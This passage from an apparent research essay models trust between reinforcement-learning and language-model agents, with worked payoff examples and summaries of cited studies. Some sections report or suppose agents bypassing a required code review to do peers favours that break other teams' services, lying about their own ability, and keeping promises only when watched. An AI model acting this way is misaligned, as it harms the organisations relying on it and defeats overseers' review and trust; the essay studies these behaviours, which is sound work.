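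An experimenter can check whether a method has produced weakness or noise by repeating the same situations many times and seeing where the failures occur. Suppose two gatekeepers each succeed in 70 of 100 encounters, with ten encounters in each of ten warehouse layouts. The noisy gatekeeper fails three times in every layout, while the weak one fails every time in three layouts and never in the other seven. With the payoffs of the worked example, a porter that always relies on the noisy gatekeeper averages 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points. A porter that has learned where the weak gatekeeper fails can work alone in those layouts and rely on it in the others, which averages (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/10 = 4.8 points.

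### Reward machines and skill at one stage

Training on part of a task requires a precise description of the parts. A reward machine provides one, as a finite set of stages with rules for moving between them. Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

R = ⟨U, u_I, Σ, δ, σ⟩

U is the set of stages, and u_I is the first stage. Σ is a set of events, such as someone pressing a button. The function δ gives the next stage for each stage and event, and σ gives the reward for each move between stages. In this version, the move that completes the task earns 1 and every other move earns 0.

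Their main example has three agents, A1, A2 and A3, and a goal that A1 has to reach. Coloured regions block the agents' paths until an agent presses the button of the same colour. A1 presses the yellow button, which lets A2 reach the green button. Pressing the green button lets A3 join A2 at the red button, which works only if two agents stand on it together. A1 can then cross the red region to the goal. If A1 reached the goal before an agent had pressed the green button, the machine would stay at the same stage and give no reward.

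An agent can learn such a task by keeping a separate set of estimates for each stage. The estimate q_u(s, a) predicts the return from taking action *a* in state *s* during stage *u*. After each step the agent updates it:

q_u(s, a) ← (1 − α) q_u(s, a) + α [r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward, u′ and s′ are the next stage and state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate.

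Because each stage has separate estimates, an agent can be made weak at one stage by changing only that stage's estimates. It would be better to train every stage and then replace those estimates with a copy from early in training than to never update them. Never updating them would also keep the agent from learning the earlier stages. Only the final move earns a reward, so an agent learns that an earlier stage is worth completing from its estimates for the stage after it. If those stay at zero, the update gives the earlier stage nothing to learn from.

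Neary and his co-authors use reward machines to divide a team's task among its members. Each agent gets a smaller machine containing only the events it needs to know. For A1, these are the yellow button, the red button and reaching the goal. If an experimenter withheld the red-button event, A1 would not know when to cross, however well it could walk. The paper gives conditions that a program can check, under which the team completes its task if every agent completes its own part. In a test where ten agents had to meet, agents using this method quickly learned to succeed, while agents using independent learning or a hierarchical version of it did not learn to do so within the allowed training.

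### Partners the agent has not met

Centeio Jorge and her co-authors treat ability as depending only on the trustee. This works for a task that one agent does alone, but in many cooperative tasks ability depends on the trustee, the task and the partner together. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, a level-1 agent can help a level-2 partner collect level-3 food but can't help a level-1 partner collect it.

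Learned habits create the same dependence even between agents of equal capacity. Suppose a gatekeeper and a porter train together, and the porter happens to wait to the left of the gate. The gatekeeper learns to open the gate when it sees someone there. If a porter from a different training run has learned to wait on the right, which would have worked just as well, the gatekeeper won't open the gate for it. The new porter might conclude that the gatekeeper favours its old partner, although the gatekeeper applies the same rule to everyone.

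If the gatekeeper succeeds with probability 0.9 for its training partner and 0.3 for strangers, relying on it is worth 5.4 points to the training partner but only 1.8 to a stranger, who would get 2 by working alone. A success rate from training is therefore poor evidence of ability with anyone else. Researchers test for this by pairing agents from separate training runs, which they call cross-play. A useful set of test partners would also include agents trained by other methods, agents that follow hand-written rules and agents with weaknesses of their own. The experimenter should not use these partners in training or to choose between saved copies of the policy, because they would then no longer be strangers.

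Dividing a task with reward machines may reduce the problem. A1 depends on its teammates only through events, so who presses the red button, and which way they walked to it, doesn't matter to A1. However, Neary and colleagues assume that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and actions. This assumption fails when two agents can block each other in a narrow corridor, and then a stranger's route matters again. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns how to divide the task while learning the policies for each part. They report that it succeeds even where agents' movements affect one another, but learning to work with known teammates is still different from working with new ones.

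### The Competence Trust Factor

A trustor also needs a way to judge a partner's ability. Frattolillo and colleagues left the function in their general trust formula open, and members of the same group at Sapienza University of Rome have since defined it for particular qualities. *Modeling a Trust Factor in Composite Tasks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Contino, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) defines it for competence, which the paper describes as the ability to complete a selected task successfully. For tasks made up of several parts, Contino and colleagues combine reward machines with a measure called the Competence Trust Factor. They report that using the factor significantly improved task performance and collaboration between agents in various scenarios.

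The buttons task shows why it helps to judge competence by stages. Suppose A2 reaches the green button in 9 of 10 attempts, but stays on the red button until A3 arrives in only 4 of 10. If the two stages are independent, A2 completes both in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of attempts. A teammate that knew only this figure might stop relying on A2 altogether, while one that knew the separate rates could leave the green button to A2 and look for another agent to stand on the red one. The reward machine already provides evidence for judging the stages separately, because its events include A2 stepping onto and off the red button.

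We can't tell from the events why A2 stepped off. In the buttons task, all three agents share the reward, so A2 gains nothing by leaving early, and lack of skill is the most likely explanation. If the agents had individual rewards, A2 might have gained more by doing something else, and a measure of completed stages would count its unwillingness as lack of skill.

The improvement Contino and colleagues report is evidence that a competence factor can help agents work together, but weaker evidence that such a factor measures ability accurately. An agent choosing between two partners only has to rank them correctly, so a factor that estimated their success rates at 0.9 and 0.8 would still lead it to the better one if the true rates were 0.6 and 0.2. The same factor would mislead an agent deciding whether to rely on the weaker partner or work alone.

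Di Rienzo and colleagues, from the same group, use a different factor, predictive reliability. They start from Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as the probability a trustor assigns to another agent performing a particular action that affects the trustor's own. A primary agent trains a small neural network to predict each other agent's actions from that agent's observations. Its trust score for a partner is the share of that partner's actions it predicts correctly. The primary agent uses these scores to choose which visible partner to communicate with, and adds the predicted action to its own observations.

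The experiment had three agents: the primary agent, a reliable partner that followed its learned policy, and an unreliable partner that took wrong actions with some probability. The primary agent's trust score was much higher for the reliable partner, and its average return was much better when it relied on that partner. But the noise made the unreliable partner both less able and harder to predict. If a partner takes a random wrong action 20% of the time, even a perfect model of its policy can predict at most 80% of its actions. The experiment therefore cannot show which problem lowered the primary agent's return. A half-trained partner that always made the same mistakes would help to separate the two, since it could earn a high trust score despite being bad at collecting food.

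### Delegating to agents with different skills

The group's later study, *Human-AI Collaboration via Trust Factors* (Fanti, Frattolillo and colleagues, 2025), applies trust factors to a collaborative puzzle game. One player is an AI agent that uses trust-aware reinforcement learning, and a large language model plays the human. The players have different skills, so the agent must decide when to delegate a task. Fanti and colleagues conclude that the team needs trust-awareness to succeed, in particular the ability to make justified decisions about delegation.

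An agent can lose points by using a single score for a partner's ability. Suppose a partner succeeds at one kind of puzzle with probability 0.9 and at another with probability 0.2, and the payoffs are those of the worked example. An agent that has only the average success rate, 0.55, will delegate both puzzles, because the expected payoff is 3.3 points for each, compared with 2 for working alone. It will average 5.4 + 1.2 = 6.6 points for the pair. An agent that has both rates will delegate the first puzzle and do the second alone, averaging 5.4 + 2 = 7.4 points.

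The study used a language model in place of the human, so its results do not show how well the agent would judge real people, whose mistakes may follow other patterns. This limitation matters less for an experiment in which both parties are artificial.

### Estimating p

To estimate *p* in the worked example, the experimenter must first make sure the trustee always helps, for instance by removing the private item. Otherwise a trustee that takes the item will look like one that tried to help and failed. If the trustee always helps, relying on it is worth 6*p* to the trustor and working alone is worth 2, so relying is better only if *p* is above 1/3.

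Suppose the trustee succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The observed rate, p̂, is 0.9, but 20 trials leave a good deal of uncertainty about the true *p*. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *n* is the number of trials, and z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval, so about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For 18 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 0.77 to 1.03, which goes above the maximum possible probability of 1.

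| Successes | 95% Wilson interval for *p* | Does relying pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.70 to 0.97 | Yes |
| 8 of 20 | 0.22 to 0.61 | Unclear |
| 80 of 200 | 0.335 to 0.469 | Yes, narrowly |
| 2 of 20 | 0.03 to 0.30 | No |

Twenty trials are enough when the trustee is clearly good or clearly bad, but the experimenter may need hundreds when its success rate is close to 1/3.

The interval also assumes that every trial has the same *p* and that the trials are independent. Trials with several partners can break both assumptions. Eighteen successes in 20 could mean that the trustee succeeded in both trials with each of nine partners and failed both with a tenth. An experimenter who wants to know how the trustee will do with a new partner needs to add partners rather than more trials with the same ones. Any number of trials with one trained network measures only that network, so a claim about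 a training method requires several networks trained from different random starting points.

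## Setting an agent's benevolence

In the worked example, even a very able trustee may take the private item if *w*, the weight it puts on the trustor's reward, is too low. An experimenter can set *w* by changing the reward the trustee trains on.

### Adding the trustor's reward

At each step of training, the trustee receives

r_trustee + w · r_trustor

instead of its own reward alone. If *w* is 1, a point for the trustor counts as much as a point for the trustee. The two rewards must be separate to begin with, because a shared team reward would lead even a selfish trustee to help.

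Without a promise, the trustee helps when p(2 + 6w) > 3, which we can rearrange as

w > (3/p − 2)/6

For a trustee with *p* = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.22. At *w* = 0.2, helping is worth 2.88, so the trustee takes the item. At *w* = 0.25, helping is worth 3.15, so it helps. Both values are so close to 3 that imperfect training could easily reverse either choice. Settings further apart, such as 0 and 0.5, would give a clearer contrast.

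The experimenter can check the result by varying the item's value. A trustee with *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.5 values helping at 4.5, so it should help when the item is worth 4 and take the item when it is worth 5. If a trustee switches between those two values, its *w* is between about 0.41 and 0.59. This check works only if the policy can observe the item's value and has trained with a range of values.

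Many researchers state the weight as an angle, the social value orientation. In *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), each player minimises its own cost times the cosine of the angle plus the other player's cost times the sine. With rewards instead of costs, the trustee maximises

cos(θ) · r_trustee + sin(θ) · r_trustor

For angles between −90° and 90°, we can divide the combined reward by cos(θ) without changing which policy is best. The trustor's reward then has weight *w* = sin(θ)/cos(θ) = tan(θ). At 0° the trustee is selfish, at 45° *w* is 1, and at 90° only the trustor's reward counts, which no finite *w* can express. A negative angle describes a trustee that is willing to give up some of its own reward to make the trustor worse off.

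| Trustee's ability, *p* | *w* above which it helps | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 9.5° |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 12.5° |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 20.9° |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33.7° |

A less able trustee needs a larger angle to make the same choice.

The conversion holds for the best policy, but training may not find that policy, and the scale of the rewards can affect which policy it finds. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) included a control that rescaled an agent's own reward and used no information about anyone else. In a game where apples regrow only if agents leave some uneaten, groups of these agents earned 302 points on average, compared with 211 for groups of ordinary selfish agents. An experimenter should therefore compare a 45° agent with a selfish agent whose rewards have a similar scale. Otherwise, some of the apparent benevolence may come from the scaling.

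The same angle can also give different weights in different formulas. One of Mohamed and colleagues' methods adds the cosine and sine terms to the agent's own score. With an angle of 45° and a strength of 1, the ratio of the others' weight to the agent's own is then 0.71/1.71, or about 0.41, instead of 1.

### Concern for one trustor or for everyone

In groups, researchers often apply the angle to the average reward of all the other agents, as in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), which splits the weight equally among them. In a group of five, a 45° trustee gives each of the other four agents' rewards 1/4 of the weight it gives its own. In the worked example with *p* = 0.9, that is enough for it to help. In a group of six, the weight falls to 1/5 and the trustee takes the item instead.

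Such a trustee also gives everyone's reward equal weight, whereas benevolence in the 1995 model implies an attachment to a particular trustor. To train that attachment, the experimenter can add only one trustor's reward to the trustee's own and let the policy observe which agent it is dealing with. A suitable test lets the trustee move 6 points from a stranger to the trustor by giving up half a point of its own. A trustee with a weight of 0.25 on each of them gains nothing from the transfer, so it declines. If it puts 0.25 on the trustor and nothing on the stranger, the transfer is worth 1.5 points to it, so it gives up the half point.

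The experimenter should also check which cue the attachment follows. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with language models from different developers. In one setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could give resources to a coworker agent, and the experimenters varied the coworker's actual model and its label independently. Claude gave resources in 51% of cases when the coworker was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8", but in only 15% when it was Opus 4.8 labelled "GPT-5.5", so its favouritism followed the label. Swapping two porters' identity markers would provide the same check in the warehouse.

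### Dislike of inequality

A trustee may also help because it dislikes having more than the trustor. A common formula for this, from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, subtracts a penalty for being behind and another for being ahead:

u = r_own − a · max(r_other − r_own, 0) − b · max(r_own − r_other, 0)

Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9. Taking the item puts the trustee 3 points ahead, so taking is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Helping is worth 1.8, with nothing subtracted, because the trustee is never ahead when it helps. The trustee therefore helps, even though the formula adds nothing for the trustor's gain.

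Giving the trustor a 10-point head start reveals the difference. The trustee can now take the item and still be behind, so taking is worth the full 3 and the trustee stops helping. A benevolent trustee with *w* = 0.5 values helping at 4.5 with or without the head start. Both policies need to observe the running totals and to have trained with unequal totals.

Disliking being behind can also lead an agent to harm others. In the apple game, agents can fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents this kind of preference and access to each other's rewards, the groups averaged −1,935 points, a total only the beam could produce. Results varied enormously between training runs, but an agent that valued the others' rewards would have had no reason to fire.

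Sometimes the name "social value orientation" covers a preference about distribution. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an angle from the rewards that agents actually receive:

θ(R) = arctan(average reward of others / own reward)

They then penalise an agent for any distance between this angle and its target. An agent with a target of 45° incurs no penalty when it and its partner each receive 2 points. If the partner's reward rises to 6, the angle becomes 71.6° and the agent is penalised, although neither reward has fallen. A trustee with *w* = 1 would count the same change as a gain of 4.

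In Cleanup, a game in which some agents must leave the orchard to clean a river so that apples will grow, groups at 0° and 45° earned almost nothing, and groups at 90° earned 564 points. A reader who mistook 45° for *w* = 1 might conclude that equal concern for others was useless in this game. For the later coin-collecting study, *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, the researchers replaced the penalty with a projection of the rewards onto the angle, which amounts to a weighted sum.

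Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, provide a separate setting for each motive:

u = (α · r_own^ρ + (1 − α) · r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

α determines how selfish the agent is, and lowering ρ makes it favour equal rewards more. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, with *w* = (1 − α)/α. The paper says agents ignore inequality at ρ = 0, but the formula already favours equal rewards there. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent can choose between 5 points for each party, or 3 for itself and 9 for the trustor. The equal outcome scores 5 at any ρ. The unequal one scores 6 at ρ = 1, so the agent chooses it. At ρ = −1 it scores only 4.5, so the agent keeps the equal outcome rather than give up 2 points to bring the trustor 4 more.

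Wei and colleagues report that agents that cared about both others' rewards and fairness earned more, and divided the rewards more equally, than selfish or purely inequality-averse agents. Concern for others' rewards seemed to encourage agents to contribute to the common good, while fairness led them to do so mutually. To change only benevolence, an experimenter should hold ρ at 1.

### Help that later rounds repay

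In repeated encounters, even a completely selfish trustee (*w* = 0) may help. Suppose the trustor never relies on the trustee again after catching it taking the item, and the trustee earns nothing when the trustor works alone. With *p* = 0.9, helping in every round has a return of 1.8/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, while taking the item brings 3 once. Helping is better if γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.9, helping has a return of 18, so the trustee could help in thousands of encounters.

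One test is a final round that isn't announced in advance, so the trustee learns it is the last only when it begins. If the trustee knew from the start that there would be ten rounds, it could work out that helping in the tenth brings no later reward. The trustor would then have no reason to rely on it in that round, and the same reasoning would apply to the ninth and every earlier round. Announcing the last round late avoids this, and the trustee still knows before it chooses that helping will bring no later reward. With *w* = 0 it should now take the item, because 3 is more than 1.8, and with *w* = 0.5 it should help.

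A trained policy also needs experience with the signal. If every training game continued for a long time, a new "last round" marker may not change the network's behavior. The experimenter should end training games at random points and show the marker each time, so that a selfish trustee can learn that taking the item in the last round increases its reward.

In another test, the experimenter hides the trustee's choice from the trustor and from anyone who might pass the information on. In the worked example, the experimenter also has to hide the result, because honest help from this trustee fails only 10% of the time and a trustor that kept receiving 0 would soon suspect theft. The experimenter could withhold all the results until the relationship is over and indicate in the trustee's observation that they are hidden.

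These tests are useful because cooperation in repeated games can have several causes. In *The triad of identity, trust and responsibility in multi-agent systems*, Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026) give agents an "elastic sense of identity" that includes the welfare of others, and trust based on experience and reputation. This combination could sustain long-term cooperation in simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But reputation can make cooperation profitable for selfish agents too, so a high rate of cooperation in such a setting would not show how much of it came from concern for others.

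A task can also rule out repayment by making only one agent depend on the other. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, placed two language-model agents in a shared code repository. One agent's tasks required changes to files that the other owned, while the owner needed only its own files. The agents had separate rewards and no instruction to help each other. Across four models, the owner still made the change in 46.9% of tasks.

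Choudhury and colleagues then made helping a greater sacrifice for one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, by limiting how many turns the owner had for each task. It helped in 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with 8 and none with 4. When they told it to help if possible, it helped in 87% of tasks with only 4 turns, so that was usually enough turns to help. An agent with a small positive *w* would behave similarly, and stop helping once it had to give up more than a certain amount. But the instruction may also have drawn the owner's attention to requests it would otherwise have missed.

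### Concern without access to the trustor's reward

To compute the weighted sum, the trustee's training algorithm needs the trustor's reward. This is easy to provide in a simulation, but agents from different developers might not share their rewards. Mohamed and colleagues replace the missing reward with an estimate. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what happened next. During training, it also receives another agent's observations and actions, and it applies the model to them to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place.

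They tested this in three games, with eight new training runs for each chosen version. In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever at a cost of 1 each so the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is therefore 17. The other two games were a version of Cleanup and the apple game, which they call Commons Harvest. The table gives the group's average total, with the average reward of its poorest member in brackets.

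| Game | Selfish agents | Benevolent, true rewards | Benevolent, estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | −0.3 (−0.25) | 17.0 (−1) | 15.7 (−1) |
| Clean Up | 248 (5) | 1,530 (0) | 1,286 (83) |
| Commons Harvest | 211 (28) | 657 (0.6) | 416 (8.5) |

The estimates produced cooperation in all three games, though they did much worse than true rewards in Commons Harvest. They don't explain why the poorest agent in Clean Up did better. In the last column, the estimates change how strongly training reinforces each action but leave the reward unchanged. When the researchers added the estimates to the reward, as they had with the true rewards, the group earned 1,512 but its poorest member earned nothing. A few agents did nearly all the cleaning while others ate. A group whose members are all highly benevolent can therefore still divide work very unevenly.

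### Guilt about a partner's loss

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, give an agent a narrower kind of concern. In their game, the agent chooses between a safe payoff and a lottery for itself and a partner. If it chooses the lottery and the partner receives less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent's reward falls by a multiple of the shortfall. For example, if the average is 12, the multiple is 1 and the partner receives 4, the agent's reward falls by 8.

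The multiple, 1.118, comes from a study of 40 people who rated their happiness as they played. It represents how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had made it. Agents with this penalty chose the safe option in 46% of rounds, close to the 48% for people. With multiples of 0, 0.5 and 1, agents chose it in 10%, 15% and 40% of rounds.

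This is weak evidence that 1.118 is the right strength for guilt. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the human data are also compatible with no guilt effect. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, and the safe rate rose with every increase in the multiple, so a somewhat higher value might have matched people better.

Guilt can also lead to different choices from benevolence, because it makes an agent careful about causing losses but gives it no reason to do the trustor a favour. Suppose the safe option gives both players 8, and the lottery gives each of them either 20 or 4 with equal probability. The average shortfall is 4, so the guilty agent values the lottery at 12 − 1.118 × 4, or about 7.5, and chooses the safe 8. An agent with any positive *w* prefers the lottery, because both players do better on average.

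### Concern in language-model agents

An experimenter using existing language models can set benevolence by prompt instead of by reward. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, in a game about maintaining a settlement on Mars. Players whose prompts described them as selfish spent an average of 8.3 units of time on shared infrastructure, compared with 40.8 for players described as altruistic and cooperative. A prompt doesn't set a numerical *w*, so the experimenter would have to estimate one by varying how much an agent must give up to help.

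Cassel and colleagues measured how much concern models show one another without such prompts. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others "for their own sake", which is close to the 1995 definition of benevolence. Averaged across seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed it in 38% of cases and four models from other developers showed it in 27% to 32%. Some of the counted behaviours, such as comforting a struggling agent, required little sacrifice. Others, such as giving up places in a queue for computing time, delayed the model's own work and so are better evidence of *w*.

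Whether Claude helped another agent also depended on how much other work it would have to neglect and how badly the agent needed help. In one test, Claude monitored conversations between agents and could stop one agent abusing another, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. It always intervened when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and less often as the number rose. This result covers only the half of the test conversations in which that number made a difference. In another test, Claude usually continued its own task when a peer expressed moderate distress or none, but almost always helped when the distress was high.

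Cassel and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, call this "apparent welfare regard" because the model might instead have a general aversion to signs of distress, or might treat helping as part of its job. The motive matters less if benevolence is defined functionally, but different motives predict different behaviour in new conditions. An agent that responds only to expressions of distress would neglect a peer that was losing badly but did not complain.

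### When reward is a poor measure of the trustor's good

Weighting the trustor's reward makes the trustee pursue that reward, whereas Mayer and his co-authors define benevolence as wanting to do good to the trustor. Suppose the gate in the warehouse leads across a rough floor. A delivery by that route earns the porter 10 points but causes wear that will later make it lose 12, and the porter's reward leaves out the wear. To a gatekeeper with *w* = 0.5, opening the gate is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so it opens the gate and leaves the porter 2 points worse off. A higher *w* makes opening the gate worth even more to the gatekeeper. If the reward included the wear, the gatekeeper would keep the gate shut at any positive *w*.

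A similar misjudgement occurred in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Clean Up. An agent that had just eaten an apple seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples would soon grow for the cleaner. When agents compared true past rewards, those with a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating altogether. When they used estimated rewards, adding a prediction of future reward roughly doubled the group's total, but the prediction was harmful when agents could see only part of the map.

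Estimated rewards create a further problem when agents value different things. When two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the others still estimated those two agents' reward at 1 per apple. A trustee that assumes the trustor shares its preferences may try to help but pursue something the trustor does not want.

With artificial agents, the experimenter can at least specify the trustor's good separately from its reward, for example as the porter's lifetime deliveries minus repairs, and keep this score out of training. If the trustee's help raises the porter's reward but lowers the score, the trustee is serving the porter's reward rather than its good. The experimenter still has to justify the score. This is especially difficult for language models, and Cassel and colleagues acknowledge assuming that what is good for people, such as kindness, is also good for models.

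### When kindness to a peer harms others

Two agents may work for the same person or organisation, whose interests can differ from either agent's. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, the system's rules required an agent to ask a reviewer for any change to a file it did not own. The reviewer was available for the first two tasks and unavailable for the next ten. The agent that owned the file could still make the change as a favour, which was within its permissions but bypassed the review. Owners did this at least once in 58.8% of runs, and in 95% of runs when the researchers used code from real projects.

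In tasks the researchers call traps, the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. Favours in these tasks broke the service 43.7% of the time, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate ranged from 1.4% or less for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to as much as 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When this happened, the agent that received the favour got what it needed, but the organisation lost both its review and a working service.

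We can represent the organisation's interests with a further weight, *v*. If a favour leaves the trustee worse off by 1, its peer better off by 6 and the organisation worse off by 10, the trustee values it at 6*w* − 1 − 10*v*. With *w* = 0.5, the trustee does the favour unless *v* is above 0.2, but with *w* = 1, *v* must be above 0.5 to prevent it. Increasing benevolence toward a peer without increasing concern for the organisation can therefore make harmful favours more likely.

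Concern for the organisation helps only if the trustee expects the harm, and by default these agents received no information about it. When an automatic check told them which earlier changes had broken something, the share of harmful favours in trap tasks fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%. Penalising harm reduced the harmful share to 24.1%, but the rate of favours also fell, to 70.5%. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped favours, and the agents that needed the changes then failed their tasks.

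The same problem arises in the 1995 paper's example of a manager with a favourite employee, so translating the model into reinforcement learning does not cause it. The organisation also relies on the trustee, which makes it another trustor. An experimenter should therefore give the organisation its own reward and measure the trustee's benevolence toward it separately.

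## Setting an agent's integrity

A trustee that puts no weight on the trustor's reward may still help because it promised to. In the worked example, whether it does depends on *c*, the internal penalty for taking the private item after a promise. To give a trained policy something like *c*, an experimenter has to state a principle precisely enough for a program to detect violations, and get the policy to follow it even when breaking it would earn more reward.

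### Promises, messages and rules

Mayer and his co-authors count several kinds of conduct as evidence of integrity, and a policy can show one without another. Promise-keeping is the easiest to test, by comparing encounters with and without a promise. If a gatekeeper opens the gate in 90% of encounters after promising to and in 60% when it has promised nothing, the promise raises the rate by 30 percentage points. Unless the gatekeeper's observation includes the promise or its network has a memory, it can't act differently after a promise, however large the training penalty for breaking one.

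Truthfulness concerns what a trustee reports about the world or itself. Suppose the trustee in the worked example can report *p* before the trustor decides, and its true *p* is 0.2. Even if it means to help, it expects 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points when the trustor relies on it and nothing when the trustor works alone, so it gains by reporting 0.9. It could then keep its promise to help in every encounter, but the trustor would average 1.2 points instead of the 2 it could earn alone. A false report is a lie only if the trustee had the correct information, so the experimenter should check that the trustee's observation contained *p*.

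A stated rule, such as opening the gate for porters in order of arrival, applies even when the gatekeeper has made no promises or reports.

As with benevolence, the most informative tests of integrity are encounters where honesty or promise-keeping lowers the gatekeeper's reward and nobody will find out what it did. If a gatekeeper keeps 95% of its promises when the porter can see the gate and 40% when the porter can't, much of its promise-keeping depends on being watched.

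### Principles that the trustor accepts

A policy can follow a rule every time and still lack integrity in Mayer's 1995 sense, because the trustor may reject the rule. Suppose a gatekeeper's rule is to serve the porter with the heavier load first. In 100 encounters with two porters waiting, it follows this rule 98 times. The porter with the heavier load arrived first in 50 of the 100 encounters, and the gatekeeper broke its rule once in those 50 and once in the other 50, so it served the first arrival 50 times.

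The gatekeeper follows the heaviest-first rule 98% of the time, but its choices match order of arrival only 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss. It has high integrity toward a porter that accepts the heaviest-first rule and low integrity toward one that thinks the gate should open in order of arrival, although it has one policy and both porters can predict it equally well. An experimenter should therefore score adherence separately for each trustor, against the principles that trustor accepts.

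Acceptance is harder to define when the trustor is also a policy. The experimenter could count a porter as accepting whichever rule brings it more reward, but then a porter with heavy loads would accept the heaviest-first rule simply because it benefits. The experimenter could instead let the porter choose between gatekeepers with different rules before it learns what load it will carry. The porter would still choose by expected reward, but it couldn't favour its own load.

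In Promise Theory, a framework that grew out of software for managing data centres, a promise constrains only the agent that makes it, and affects another agent only if that agent accepts it (Burgess, 2026, *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*). Where the offer and the acceptance differ, only the overlap takes effect. If the gatekeeper promises an open gate from noon to two and the porter accepts an open gate from one to three, the experimenter should score only the hour from one to two.

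However, an agent can accept a promise without accepting the principles of the agent that makes it. For example, a porter might accept a gatekeeper's offer to open the gate but object to its selling passage to the highest bidder. Burgess also holds the receiver responsible for the outcome if a promise fails, since it could have arranged an alternative. This is sensible advice for a porter, but it doesn't help the porter judge the gatekeeper's integrity.

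*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a training system that uses stakeholders' arguments to decide whether a rule applies. Each stakeholder has a model containing its arguments. In one example, a rule forbids an autonomous taxi to stop on the road. The taxi company's argument is that taxis are an exception, and law enforcement's is that the exception doesn't hold if there is a parking spot nearby. If the rule still applies given these arguments and the taxi has stopped, the system records a violation.

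An experimenter could give each trustor a model of this kind. Alcaraz combines the arguments into a single verdict and ranks the stakeholders to settle some deadlocks, but Mayer's condition requires a verdict from each trustor's point of view, so the experimenter would have to run the judgement once per trustor.

### A penalty and its price

The simplest way to make a policy follow a principle is to subtract a penalty *c* from its training reward after each violation. Here, a program subtracts *c* if the trustee takes the item after promising to help. Training then makes promise-breaking less likely if the penalty outweighs the gain.

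For a trustee with *w* = 0 and *p* = 0.9, helping is worth 1.8. Taking the item after a promise is worth 3 − c, so the trustee helps only if *c* exceeds 1.2. If the item is worth 5, *c* must exceed 3.2. In general, for an item worth *v*, the trustee keeps its promise when

c > v − p(2 + 6w)

| Value of the item | Penalty needed if *w* = 0 | Penalty needed if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | None |
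| 5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 48.2 | 45.5 |

A trustee with *c* = 2 and *w* = 0 therefore keeps its word when the item is worth 3 and breaks it when the item is worth 5. Alcaraz makes the same objection to penalties in general, arguing that if rewards have no upper limit, no finite penalty guarantees that a violation will never be worthwhile. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would turn a loss into zero, which makes the violation attractive, and a second violation would carry no further penalty.

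Training should penalize the trustee whenever it breaks a promise, even if the trustor doesn't notice. Suppose the penalty *c* is 2 but training applies it only when the trustor catches the trustee, which happens half the time. The expected penalty is then 1, and the trustee takes an item worth 3. If the trustee can also tell when the trustor is watching, it will learn to keep its promises only when watched.

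Combining several principles in one penalty can weaken all of them. In Woodgate and Ajmeri's *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (2025), agents gather berries and can throw them to one another. After each action, an agent checks whether the change in everyone's well-being satisfies each of three principles, such as that the worst-off agent should do better. It then adds the average of the three judgements to its reward. If promise-keeping were one of the principles, approval for a fair division could cancel disapproval for a broken promise. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative that would prevent this by making the total negative if any judgement is negative.

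A trustee that is penalized for breaking a promise will still break it if the item is valuable enough. This is useful to an experimenter who wants different degrees of integrity, because the value at which the trustee gives in can be measured. The experimenter raises the item's value until the trustee stops helping, first without a promise and then with one. For a trustee with *p* = 0.9, *w* = 0 and *c* = 2, the switching points are 1.8 and 3.8. With *w* = 0.5, they are 4.5 and 6.5. The difference is 2 in both cases, since ability and benevolence move both points by the same amount. As before, the trustee has to observe the item's value and train with a range of values.

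### Agents that learn only from a norm

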